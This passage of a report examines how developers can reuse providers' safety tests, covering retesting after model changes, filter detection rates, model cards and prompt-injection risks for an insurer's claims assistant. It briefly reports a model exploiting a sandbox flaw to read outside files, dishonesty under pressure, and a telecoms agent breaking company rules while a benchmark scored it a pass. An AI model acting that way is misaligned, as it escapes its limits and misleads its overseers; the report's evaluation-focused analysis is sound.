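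### Which changes need a full retest?

A full retest repeats every test behind the developer's risk assessment and replaces any results taken from the provider with new ones. A partial retest runs the fixed and fresh cases, a set of harmful requests and a set of innocent ones. It becomes a full retest if the results change by more than chance would explain. No study has established an exact boundary between the two, but the measurements support a rough division.

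| Change | Retest | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights, or LoRA on general instructions and answers | Full | Refusals weakened in all 18 of Cao and colleagues' full fine-tunes and in most of the LoRA ones |
| LoRA on a narrow task | Partial, for every trained version | Often a small effect, but with large exceptions and differences between random seeds |
| Merging with another model | Full | Neither model's test results describe the combination |
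| Pruning, with or without retraining | Full | Large losses of refusals, and recovery depends on the retraining data |
| 4-bit quantization | Partial | Effects go in both directions |
| Adding a safety patch | Partial, plus task accuracy | Some patched models became worse overall |
| New model version from the provider | Full | Four of nine newer models misbehaved more often |
| Same version name | Partial, on a schedule | The provider may change the service without notice |

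Nearly all of these studies measure refusals of harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about whether a changed model is more likely to obey a forged letter. The insurer should therefore include its own forged letters in every partial retest. It does not have to retest the payment limits when only the model changes, because those limits are in the payment software.

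## Do general tests find the harms of a particular application?

Retesting shows a developer whether a model's results have changed since the provider measured them, but it can't reveal a harm that the test doesn't cover. The insurer can start from a published attack success rate when it assesses the forged letter, but it has no such rate for the wrong answer about water damage, because providers do not test models on this insurer's policy terms. Even a flawless system card therefore gives the insurer almost no information about that hazard.

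### A polite answer that cost money

Air Canada's chatbot made this kind of mistake. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt used the airline's website to look for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to another page of the website, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-fare tickets, applied for the discount within a week, and spent months asking for a refund that the airline refused.

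British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) that the chatbot's answer was negligent misrepresentation. To win such a claim, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just a part of the website, for which the airline was responsible. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to the $812.02 that CoSAI cites.

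Nobody attacked the chatbot, and its answer was polite and on topic. The answer would have passed a general safety test, which checks for content such as hate speech, weapons instructions or encouragement of self-harm. It was wrong only because it contradicted the airline's own policy, so only the airline could have written a test to catch it. That test could have been a list of questions about fares, with the correct answers copied from the policy pages. It would have been inexpensive, and the airline could have rerun it whenever the policy or the chatbot changed.

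The case shows who pays for such an answer, but not how often foundation models give one. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a foundation model.

### One filter, many lists of harms

Most measurements of this gap come from studies of filters, classifiers that flag unsafe questions or answers. Each filter is built around a particular list of harms. Researchers also use filters to score answers in safety tests, as An and colleagues did with Llama Guard 2, and if the filter misses a violation, the test counts the answer as safe. The evidence is indirect, though, because providers also use other judges and human experts.

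In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025), Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues at Bloomberg, which sells data and software to financial firms, tested four general filters on data from four red-teaming exercises. The exercises targeted systems that answer financial questions. Trained annotators judged that 5,898 of the 10,400 inputs and 772 of the 7,340 outputs broke the team's rules. At their default settings, the filters caught only 7% to 22% of those inputs and 1% to 12% of those outputs.

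Many of the questions that the filters missed would be harmless in other applications. Almost none of the filter set-ups flagged "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a stock-market fund. A general assistant may answer it with a disclaimer, but a broker has legal duties when it recommends an investment. General lists can also be too strict for a particular application. A question about a company's history of child labour may count as unsafe, although an investment analyst has good reason to ask it.

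Adding the missing categories to the filters' instructions helped little. One filter, ShieldGemma, caught 35% of risky inputs instead of 10%, but it also flagged 32.8% of 649 ordinary business questions. Even a much lower rate of false alarms can be a problem. If one question in 10,000 is malicious and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it blocks about 100 legitimate questions for every malicious one, even if it catches every malicious one.

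Three other studies tested general filters on different test sets. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drew rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, used language models to write examples that broke or obeyed them, and tested 19 filters. *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derived 1,020 pairs of questions and answers from Chinese financial regulations. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used 1,100 malicious medical requests written for the study, such as how to poison someone without detection. All four studies tested a version of Llama Guard 3, Meta's free filter.

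| What the test covers | Study | Share of violations that Llama Guard 3 caught |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious medical requests | Li and colleagues | 98.6% |
| Cyberattacks and malware | Kang and colleagues | 69.8% |
| Fraud, insider trading and other financial misuse | Kang and colleagues | 49.0% |
| Rules for financial question answering | Gehrmann and colleagues | 22% |
| Cheating, student privacy and other harms in education | Kang and colleagues | 19.0% |
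| Chinese financial regulations | Dou and colleagues | about 14% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because Li and colleagues used a smaller version of the filter than Kang and Dou and their colleagues did, and each team produced its examples differently. But the range is so wide that a developer would learn very little from a single detection rate for this filter.

The last figure is an estimate, because Dou and colleagues report F1 scores instead of detection rates. F1 combines R, the share of violations that a filter catches, with P, the share of its alarms that are correct:

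F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Llama Guard 3 scored 0.24 on F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged questions that are violations) and recall (the share of violations that are flagged). In this test, 73% of the questions were violations, so flagging questions at random would give a precision of about 73%. If Llama Guard 3's precision was between 73% and 100%, it flagged about 14% of the violations.

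F1 scores can mislead for the same reason. A filter that flagged every question would score 0.84 on this test, higher than GPT-5.1 (0.74) and all the general filters (0.11 to 0.52). The researchers' own filter, FinGuard, scored 0.90, only modestly better than flagging everything. Its result on answers is more convincing, because it scored 0.85 and flagging every answer would score only 0.47.

#### Chinese, Singlish and German

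The same general filters did far worse on the Chinese financial rules than on general tests of questions, where they averaged 0.72 to 0.87. Some of that drop may come from the language rather than the subject, but language is unlikely to explain all of it, since one of the weak performers was Qwen3Guard, which the Chinese company Alibaba built.

The insurer would face the same uncertainty with its German-speaking customers. To resolve it, the insurer could write one set of insurance questions and one set of general harmful requests, and run both in English and German. If the model or filter failed only on the insurance questions, in both languages, the subject would be the likely cause. If it failed on both sets, but only in German, the insurer would know to look at the language.

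#### Building a filter from a company's own rules

Dou and colleagues also tested whether FinGuard could learn rules from institutions it had never seen. They trained it further on ten of those institutions' policy documents, without any human-labelled examples. It then caught 88% of 100 expert-written violations, up from about 52% (calculated from the F1 scores). A company's written policies may therefore be enough to build a useful filter. However, the test contained no harmless questions, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. The insurer would have to add ordinary claims questions to find out how many the filter blocks by mistake.

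Any filter also needs retesting after an update. Kang and colleagues found that Llama Guard caught 36% of violations of messaging platforms' rules in version 2, 49% in version 3 and 55% in version 4. Over the same versions, the share of data protection violations it caught fell from 60% to 25% to 3%.

### Attacks, bad advice and silence in medicine

Llama Guard 3's success with malicious medical requests shows that general tools can work well in a specialised field when requests look criminal. But it also blocked 7.4% of 1,000 legitimate clinical questions. OpenAI's moderation service blocked 0.2% of those questions but caught only 46% of the malicious requests. Li and colleagues also placed Llama Guard in front of a Llama 3.1 model that already gave few unsafe answers. The share of unsafe answers fell from 1.6% to 0.1%, but the score for offering a safe alternative, such as advice to see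 a doctor, fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100. The filter might still suit the insurer, but it would make a patient helpline almost useless.

Even two tests in the same field can give conflicting results. The UltraMedical family looked safer than the models it was made from on the benchmark for robotic health attendants. On the test by Li and colleagues, an UltraMedical model gave unsafe answers to 61.2% of requests, compared with 1.6% for the original Llama model. A hospital that knew only that both were medical safety tests could not tell which result applied to its patients.

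Most patients don't intend to harm anyone, and the risk to them is bad advice. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) reports a physician-led evaluation of 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 ordinary patient questions. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama 3. Those models are now old, but *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found that newer medical agents also differ in safety. Their pass rates for clinical safety in realistic conversations ranged from 56% to 99%. The best agents noticed risks specific to the patient. For example, GPT-5.5 declined to recommend a beta-blocker to someone with asthma.

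The agents' most common failing was to recognise that a patient was suicidal but not give the number of a crisis line. A test that looks for dangerous content would pass such a reply because the reply contains none. *IatroBench* (2026) argues that existing safety benchmarks focus on what models say and neglect what they leave out. It cites a study of 31 models on 100 real specialist consultations, in which 76.6% of the clinical errors were omissions. A tester needs to know what an answer should have contained to find a dangerous omission, which in medicine requires a clinician.

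### Starting from the application

*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) lists the harms relevant to its own applications. The team begins with published lists of AI risks and the laws that apply, then considers how each risk could arise in practice and whether the organisation could tolerate it. A maker of aerospace parts may not need to worry about hateful content but can't accept wrong technical data, while the opposite may be true of a companion chatbot. Legal, product, technical and compliance staff then review the list. To keep it manageable, the team divides a category only when its parts need different safeguards.

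The three main categories in GovTech's list are undesirable content, specialised advice and political content. A question about a session of parliament is harmless for most chatbots, but people could take a government chatbot's answer as an official opinion. The definitions follow Singapore law, and some test prompts are in Singlish, a local form of English that draws on Malay, Chinese dialects and Tamil. One prompt is a request for a supplier of "kpods", which are drug-laced vapes. A model trained mostly on Western text might not recognise the word.

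GovTech tests the finished application through a single interface, sending it prompts as a user would and looking only at the replies. It wrote 1,600 basic prompts and used attack templates to turn them into 33,600 harder ones. Another language model judged the replies, and the safety score was the share it judged safe. In a trial, two public-facing chatbots responded quite differently because their configurations and contexts differed. The tests exposed risks early enough for the teams to address them before launch. The trial shows that such testing is practical, but the paper gives no scores, so it doesn't show how many harms a general test would have missed.

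In some cases, GovTech's method treats a refusal as the safe result. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot whose owner may not want it to discuss self-harm at all, even safely and kindly. A reply that avoids the subject could therefore pass the refund company's test but fail *PatientAgentBench*.

Refusals are a poor measure of safety when the application is meant to answer the question, since an airline chatbot that declined every question about fares would be useless. GovTech's list also has no category for wrong answers about an organisation's own rules, and the paper leaves usefulness to separate tests. A developer who copied the list unchanged could miss an error like Air Canada's, even after testing the finished application.

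### Scripts, attackers and ordinary users

Testers can also miss a harm because of the method they use. NIST compared three testing methods in a pilot of its ARIA programme, described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Five organisations submitted seven applications, which had to discuss TV series without giving away the plot, plan meals around a user's diet, or plan a trip. These tasks stand in for more serious ones. For example, an application that reveals the end of a series might also reveal private information.

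NIST sent each application a fixed script of prompts (model testing), had people attack it (red teaming), and had others use it normally (field testing). NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk.

| Application | Fixed script | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
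| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The travel planner's risk score was highest when attackers tested it, the TV guide's when ordinary users did, and the meal planner's when the script did. A developer who used only the script would have given the travel planner a quarter of the risk score that attackers gave it.

This evidence is weak, because the scripts contained only three to eight prompts per task. The meal prompts may also have been unusually hard, since one asked for hamburgers "the more raw, the better". NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other. All three methods, including "model testing", tested finished applications, so the pilot doesn't show what a test of the bare model would have missed.

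Developers can't rely on users' reports instead of checking for mistakes. In the TV guide's field test, users gave spoilers the lowest possible score in questionnaires, but annotators who read the conversations gave broken rules a score of 3.26. Part of the difference may be that withholding permitted information also counted as breaking the rules. But users may also fail to report a mistake because they don't recognise it, as when Moffatt believed the chatbot and bought the tickets.

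### When every part works

Some harms belong to no single component. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, illustrate this with an invented mental-health chatbot at a workplace:

1. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed."
2. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and working late.
3. An outside service reads all this and classifies it as a mental-health crisis.
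4. The system passes a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply.
5. The employee ends up with a formal report on file.

Each component did roughly what its designer intended, but together they turned a stressful moment into an official case. A test of the language model alone would find that it replies appropriately to a person in crisis. The model's input doesn't show that the crisis came from the previous step.

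Neumann and Singh call this a cascade. They argue that cascades are hard to audit because different companies control the components, each company sees only its own part, and the components in use can change from one request to the next. Agents make auditing even harder because they choose their tools as they go.

Someone who typed the employee's sentence into the finished system could discover the unnecessary report, but only if the test included the right stored data. With an empty message history, the same sentence might never have triggered the crisis plan, so testers need realistic records as well as realistic questions. Neumann and Singh accept that application tests can reveal some of these effects, but point out that these tests often cannot identify the cause or the company that should fix it.

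The insurer could have a similar problem with questions about water damage. Suppose a customer bought a policy in 2019 and the terms have since changed. If the insurer's search tool fetches the current wording and the model summarises it accurately, the answer is wrong even though neither component malfunctioned. The insurer would find the error only by testing with customers whose policies have different dates.

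Neumann and Singh offer an argument without measurements, so they don't show how common cascades are. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical advice from AI systems, provides a small piece of evidence. Many of the specialised medical assistants seemed to do better without the study's extra instructions, probably because their makers had already given them carefully written ones. So two sensible sets of instructions may have worked less well together than one alone.

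Nobody can test every combination of components, since ten components with two possible versions each can form 1,024 different systems. Neumann and Singh want audits of cascades to complement tests of models. Testing each model first at least removes one possible cause when the whole system fails.

### Dangers that every application shares

Application developers can also take on too much of the testing. For dangers that are the same in every application, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, one test by specialists makes more sense than thousands of tests by developers who could not judge the model's answers.

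The filter studies offer some support for this division of labour. In the test by Kang and colleagues, all 19 filters caught a larger share of cybersecurity violations than of financial ones. General tools seem better at detecting dangers that many applications share than breaches of one industry's rules.

Goh and colleagues worry that their method could shift the burden of testing away from the companies that train the most advanced models. They stress that application tests should complement those companies' rigorous evaluations, not replace them. If a provider answered every concern about its model by telling customers to test their own applications, most of them couldn't do the work.

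The share of risk that providers' tests cover depends partly on who would suffer the harm. General misuse tests mainly address the first of the insurer's five hazards, dangerous instructions. That hazard may contribute the least to the insurer's likely losses, but its worst possible harm to the public could outweigh that of the other four combined. A regulator could therefore reasonably value provider testing far more than the insurer does.

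Even a danger that all applications share can take a different form in a specialised field. When Li and colleagues disguised requests about chemical and biological weapons as medical questions, Grok 4.3 gave unsafe answers to 75.5% of them, but to only about 1% of the requests in the other nine categories. A hospital can act on this without its own weapons experts by asking the provider whether the provider's specialists have tested weapons requests phrased in medical terms, and in which languages.

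## What do application developers learn from providers, and how do they use it?

Providers should list the kinds of weapons requests they have tested in the system card or, for most open-weight models, the shorter model card, so that a hospital using the model does not have to ask. To use a published result in its own risk assessment, a developer needs to know which version the provider tested, with what settings and safeguards, and for which harms. It also needs to know how hard the attackers tried, how often they succeeded, and what the provider left untested or could not fix. If any of this is missing, the developer may not be able to tell whether the result applies to the service it buys.

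### A closed model and an open-weight model

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers most of this list. Such coverage is recent; according to VentureBeat, prompt injection was for years a known risk that nobody quantified.

The entries about a model's weaknesses may be the most useful to a developer. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than Anthropic's other recent models and more often complies when instructed in the system prompt to assert something it knows to be false. A developer who writes the system prompt can act on this finding. If the insurer's prompt contained an outdated line about water damage, the model might repeat it even with the correct policy in its context, so the insurer should test for this. An outside tester also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident as low-severity.

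Some of a provider's fixes never reach developers. Anthropic dealt with several issues in the earlier Mythos 5 mainly by changing the system prompt of its consumer product, and left changes to the model's training for later releases. Developers who used the model without that prompt had to write their own fixes.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Alibaba, assessed on its 2025 open-weight model Qwen 3, scored zero on every question about risks or about safeguards trained into the model.

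| What a developer needs | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Qwen 3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Named, with comparisons to earlier models | Change log and a system for numbering versions |
| Settings and safeguards | Many results for both the bare model and the consumer product | No risk test results |
| Harms covered | Misuse in 16 areas, weapons, cyberattacks, prompt injection, the model's own misbehaviour | No list of the risks considered |
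| Attack effort | 15 or 200 tries in the injection tests | No risk test results |
| Failure rates | Yes | No risk test results |
| Known weaknesses | Several, including dishonesty under pressure | None that met the index's criteria |

Open weights do not explain the difference, because IBM's Granite 3.3 is also an open-weight model and IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history. Newer Qwen models may come with better documentation.

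Even a good card can mislead a developer who learns of it second-hand. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers, but Anthropic's claim of near immunity was about its own software, not other companies' software, such as an insurer's claims assistant.

### How much do providers publish?

Across the 13 companies, Wan and colleagues found that the closer a question came to measured safety, the fewer companies answered it.

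| Published information | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| List of risks considered | 9 |
| List of safeguards trained into the model | 8 |
| Which safeguard addresses which risk | 5 |
| Names of outside risk evaluators | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| How well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
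| Code and prompts for repeating the safeguard tests | 0 |

The companies scored highest on questions about protections for downstream use, such as recommended defences and guidance for developers, averaging 75%. They averaged 32% on questions about risks. A developer is therefore more likely to get a recommended filter than the test results that would show whether it is needed.

The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the researchers replaced 55 of the index's 100 questions and made others stricter. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had once disclosed, and only 7 of the 23 companies contacted prepared a report for the index, compared with 14 of 19 the year before. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which also covers 13 organisations, describes uneven progress in public reporting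 while providers increasingly share information privately.

### Products built on the models

Many companies buy a finished agent, or a platform for building one, from a firm that depends on a model provider. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents, using public information as of the end of 2025. Nearly all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also train the underlying model. None of the sampled companies that built on another company's model had published an equivalent document.

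Companies disclosed the least about business platforms, the type of product the insurer would be most likely to buy. For these, 66% of the safety entries were blank, compared with 44% for chat assistants. HubSpot, for instance, had an outside firm try to break into its agent builder, Breeze, but published neither the method nor the results. HubSpot's customers may build agents it did not foresee, using OpenAI models they cannot inspect.

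Where an entry is blank, the developer may still have run a test, but buyers cannot use a test they never see. The index uses only public information, and just four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments when the researchers asked for corrections.

Staufer and colleagues note that dependence on so few models could simplify evaluation by letting evaluators concentrate on them. They also warn that documents covering only the model may give buyers "false assurance", since an agent's safety also depends on its tools, memory and planning. This warning matters more to the insurer than the possible simplification, because attacks on the same undefended model can succeed often in one set of tasks and never in another. Even a perfect model card would therefore leave the insurer with most of its uncertainty about forged letters.

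### A safety card for open-weight models

Developers who download a model may have no sales representative or contract through which to ask questions, so they depend heavily on its model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card, 376 had content the researchers classed as safety content, and 106 had a policy on acceptable uses.

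The figure of 376 is probably too high. The researchers appear to have searched the cards for keywords, and their list for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers includes any word beginning with "capabilit". A card that mentioned a model's coding capabilities would therefore count. Cards that did discuss safety often contained only a warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no explanation of what anyone had tested.

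The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much governance-related content the model cards contained. The publisher mattered more, and Meta's and Google's cards had more safety terms than the cards for Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the cards do not mention it.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card. Its publisher would fill in:

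- which other models shaped this one, including models that wrote its training examples or judged its answers
- how the publisher trained it to be safe, and whether people or another AI gave the feedback
- how it responds to harmful requests that are direct, reworded, framed as fiction or spread over several turns
- the size and date of the tests, and who or what judged the answers
- known failures and anything left untested.

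The first item covers a problem that ordinary model cards leave out. A model that learned to refuse requests by imitating a commercial model may have picked up that model's blind spots, and a developer who doesn't know about the imitation can't look for them.

The card would also include a rule for anyone who modifies the model: "Safety properties do not automatically transfer to derivative models." The results would apply only to the exact release tested. Anyone who fine-tuned, merged or distilled the model (trained another model on its outputs) would have to test again and update or replace the card. Chae and colleagues did no experiments on this, but the fine-tuning studies support them. Their suggested minimum, a spot check of the most important safety scenarios, looks inadequate because refusals can weaken a good deal from one training run to the next by chance, and a handful of questions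 could easily miss that.

The template would help the insurer less than it would help a company worried about harmful requests. Its section on prompt injection covers users who tell the model to ignore its instructions, but it has no entry for instructions hidden in a document. Many entries, such as whether the model resists role-play attacks, are tick boxes. A tick cannot show how the failure rate rises with the number of tries, as it did for Opus 4.6. The template makes safety benchmarks optional, on the grounds that knowing where a model came from matters more. The failure rate matters at least as much to a company deciding how much money an assistant may pay out.

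Critics of mandatory disclosure point out that nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform consumers. Chae and colleagues reply that developers are more sophisticated, though that depends on the developer.

### What developers worry about and what they test

For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on pre-trained models, surveyed 86 others, and sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. In the survey, 86% of respondents agreed that gaps in their technical knowledge made it difficult to work on safety, which weakens the reply from Chae and colleagues.

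The survey respondents worried about nearly every risk, but their concern about each was not proportional to how often it leads to public incidents. A single incident can appear in several rows of the table.

| Concern | Respondents who rated it very or extremely important | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Content of fine-tuning data | 97% | 7.6% |
| Content of the original training data | 96% | 0.5% |
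| Data storage and handling | 84% | 3.1% |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 87% | 2% |
| Unreliable behaviour | 87% | 50.3% |
| Malicious use | 87% | 27.7% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 81% | 30.9% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 78% | 32.4% |

This mismatch does not prove that developers worry about the wrong things. The database relies on public reports, and a reporter can see a chatbot insult a customer but not the training example that caused it. The database also includes failures of self-driving cars, which have little to do with a claims assistant.

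Developers' practices lag behind their worries. On a four-point scale of how regularly they tested, respondents averaged 3.22 for the model's behaviour but only 2.94 for misuse, and 27% gave misuse testing low priority or skipped it. Collecting users' feedback on safety was the least frequent practice in the survey. Of the 16 interviewees, 14 described testing their models, but some only tried a few randomly chosen questions, while others combined automatic measures with human review. Only five described studying the safety information about a model, and three described working out which subjects would be sensitive for their users.

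Respondents rated poor documentation and a shortage of staff as their greatest difficulties. One interviewee complained that public benchmarks often did not match the project's important tasks. Better cards could improve the documentation, but developers would still need staff to act on it.

All of this is self-reported, and only about one in ten participants worked on systems whose failure could kill someone or cause serious damage. Developers of medical or industrial software may be more thorough.

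### Does provider testing lead developers to test less?

Eight of the 16 interviewees said they relied on the companies behind their models to follow good safety practice, often because they trusted the company's reputation. At least six of those eight also did their own testing, since 14 of the 16 did. Their reliance is consistent with the fear that provider testing makes developers careless, but the interviews don't show whether it had that effect, because Gao and colleagues did not measure how much these developers would have tested without a provider to rely on.

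Providers' testing could also lead developers to test more. A card that reports a high failure rate for hidden instructions may prompt a developer to test for them, and the developer can copy the provider's method. At a start-up with nobody to run tests, there is no in-house testing for the provider's work to replace.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would ask two groups of developers to build the same application on the same model, and show only one group a reassuring system card. They would then compare what each group tested and how many failures remained in the finished applications. Comparing existing companies would be less informative, because careful companies may choose well-documented models.

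Counting hours of testing would not be enough. Suppose two insurers each planned 100 hours of tests and cut them to 70 after reading the same card.

| Hazard | Original plan | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions | 40 hours | 10 hours | 28 hours |
| Forged letters and wrong answers about cover | 60 hours | 60 hours | 42 hours |
| Total | 100 hours | 70 hours | 70 hours |

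Insurer A cut only the tests that resembled the provider's, which is sensible if the provider's results hold in A's application. Insurer B took false reassurance from the card. It concluded that the model was safe in general, cut all its testing by 30%, and now spends 18 fewer hours on hazards on which the card had almost no information. B's mistake would be less likely if the provider stated clearly in the card what it had not tested.

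### Why do providers withhold detail?

One company that declined to take part in the index told Wan and colleagues that this kind of transparency did not suit businesses that sell to other businesses. Yet the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues think business customers may demand more information because they take on a model's risks when they build on it.

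Liability is a more serious reason for providers not to disclose weaknesses. If a provider publishes a weakness and someone is later harmed by it, the document may help that person sue. But if the provider stays silent, the harm can still occur, and the developer is left to discover the weakness, perhaps as Air Canada did, and to pay for it. This gives developers a good reason to want disclosure but gives providers no reason to volunteer it.

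Providers also fear that details will help attackers. This is a sound reason to withhold working attacks and a filter's exact rules, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of attempts or the failure rate in each setting, both of which Anthropic published for Opus 4.6. Eight of the 13 companies in the index describe how they protect their weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues believe that disclosing this much detail does little or no harm to security. Anthropic and Google are among the eight, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

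Competition is a better explanation for secrecy about training data and computing power than for secrecy about safety tests, although no company wants to publish a failure rate worse than its rival's. IBM's score suggests that competition does not force companies to be secretive. But IBM said its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million, and a company that has spent far more on a leading model has more to protect.

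Confidential disclosure would address some of these concerns if it reached developers as well as governments. The insurer needs to know how often instructions hidden in documents succeeded, after how many tries and with which safeguards running, and whether any of those documents were in German, but it does not need the text of the attacks.

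## How can provider tests be reused in an application's risk assessment?

Suppose the insurer's provider discloses that it sent the model 1,000 documents with hidden instructions, and that the model followed none of them. (The figures are invented.) How many of its own tests the insurer can skip depends on how closely the provider's test set-up resembled the claims assistant. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) describes a deployed agent as a combination of the model and its settings, the prompt, the company's policy documents, the tools, the permissions and the environment, including the users. A change to any of these can change what the agent does, so evidence about one deployment applies to another only if someone can show why it should.

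### Six conditions for relying on a result

A developer can use a provider's result in place of its own test if all of these conditions hold:

1. The provider tested the same model version with the same settings.
2. The provider tested for the harm in question.
3. The application's inputs and tools fall within the range that the provider tested.
4. The simulated attacker was at least as strong as the one the developer expects.
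5. The provider has disclosed its method and numbers.
6. The result is still current.

Any of the six conditions can fail while the other five hold. If one fails, the test result may still be useful evidence, but the developer has to decide how much weight to give it.

Settings can change test results even when the model version is the same. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran the same prompts on Llama 3.1 8B under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. For about 7.5% of prompts, a single run gave a different verdict from the majority of the 20. Even at temperature zero, the most repeatable setting, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures about 5.5% of the time. A provider that asked each question once may therefore have missed failures that the insurer's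 customers will encounter.

Huang found an untested harm in 456 recorded runs of a telecoms support agent that used a Claude model from early 2025. Company rules forbade the agent to restore a phone line after its contract had ended. In one run, the agent read that the contract had ended, restored the line anyway and handed the customer over to a human. The benchmark required only the handover, so it scored the run as a success. The agent broke the rule in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied, and the benchmark passed 22 of those 30. A larger benchmark of the same kind would have had the same gap, because a low failure rate does not show that violations are rare unless someone also counts the violations that the benchmark passes.

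*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that a clean result on one set of inputs also puts no upper limit on failures on another. Suppose the model obeys every hidden instruction in German and none in English. If the provider tests it on 1,000 documents drawn at random from a collection in which one in 1,000 is German, it has a 37% chance of a clean result. If half of the forged letters the insurer receives are in German, that half will work.

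The test may also have allowed fewer attempts than a real attacker would make. Someone who can earn €500 from a letter has good reason to keep trying, and more attempts can make success much more likely. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface were more than four times as likely to succeed within 200 tries as in one.

When a provider discloses only some of its test numbers, the rate of harmful responses can be unclear, as in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model. Kaur notes that the card reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, about 1.2%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not disclose how many of those were harmful. The number could be anywhere from 4 to 20, so the rate per response, which is what users experience, could be from 0.2% to 1.2%. In nine such documents from leading AI companies, Kaur found only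 one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator.

Results also go out of date even when the model stays the same, because attackers find new techniques. The CAITLYN scanner, for example, stopped nearly all known attacks but few that used techniques new to it.

### Guarantees that depend on assumptions

Engineers handle conditions like these with assume-guarantee reasoning. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, define a component's contract as a pair ⟨A, G⟩, where A is a set of assumptions about the component's surroundings and G is a set of guarantees about its behaviour when those assumptions hold. The supplier shows that G follows from A, and the integrator, the company building the component into a larger system, checks that A is true in that system. If A is false, the contract guarantees nothing about the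 component's behaviour.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The contract's assumption is that a separate policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and its guarantee is that the agent stays within the authorised limit. If the policy service supplies a limit ten times too high, the agent can satisfy the contract while the company loses money.

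A contract for the insurer's model might guarantee that no more than 1% of attacks succeed, assuming a particular model version, English documents, the provider's injection detector switched on, and an attacker with at most 15 tries. The insurer could compare each assumption with its own application and see that letters in German violate the one about English documents, which it could not tell from the 1% alone.

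Šljivo and colleagues also distinguish strong contracts, which hold in every system the supplier has in mind, from weak contracts, which hold only in some. Anthropic similarly published attack success rates with and without its detectors, so a developer can choose the figure that matches its own set-up.

Car software can sometimes come with a firm guarantee, but a language model can't. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, therefore propose contracts that hold with a stated probability. In the worst case, every input that breaks an assumption leads to a failure, which gives the limit:

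P(failure) ≤ P(A is false) + P(A is true) × P(G fails when A is true)

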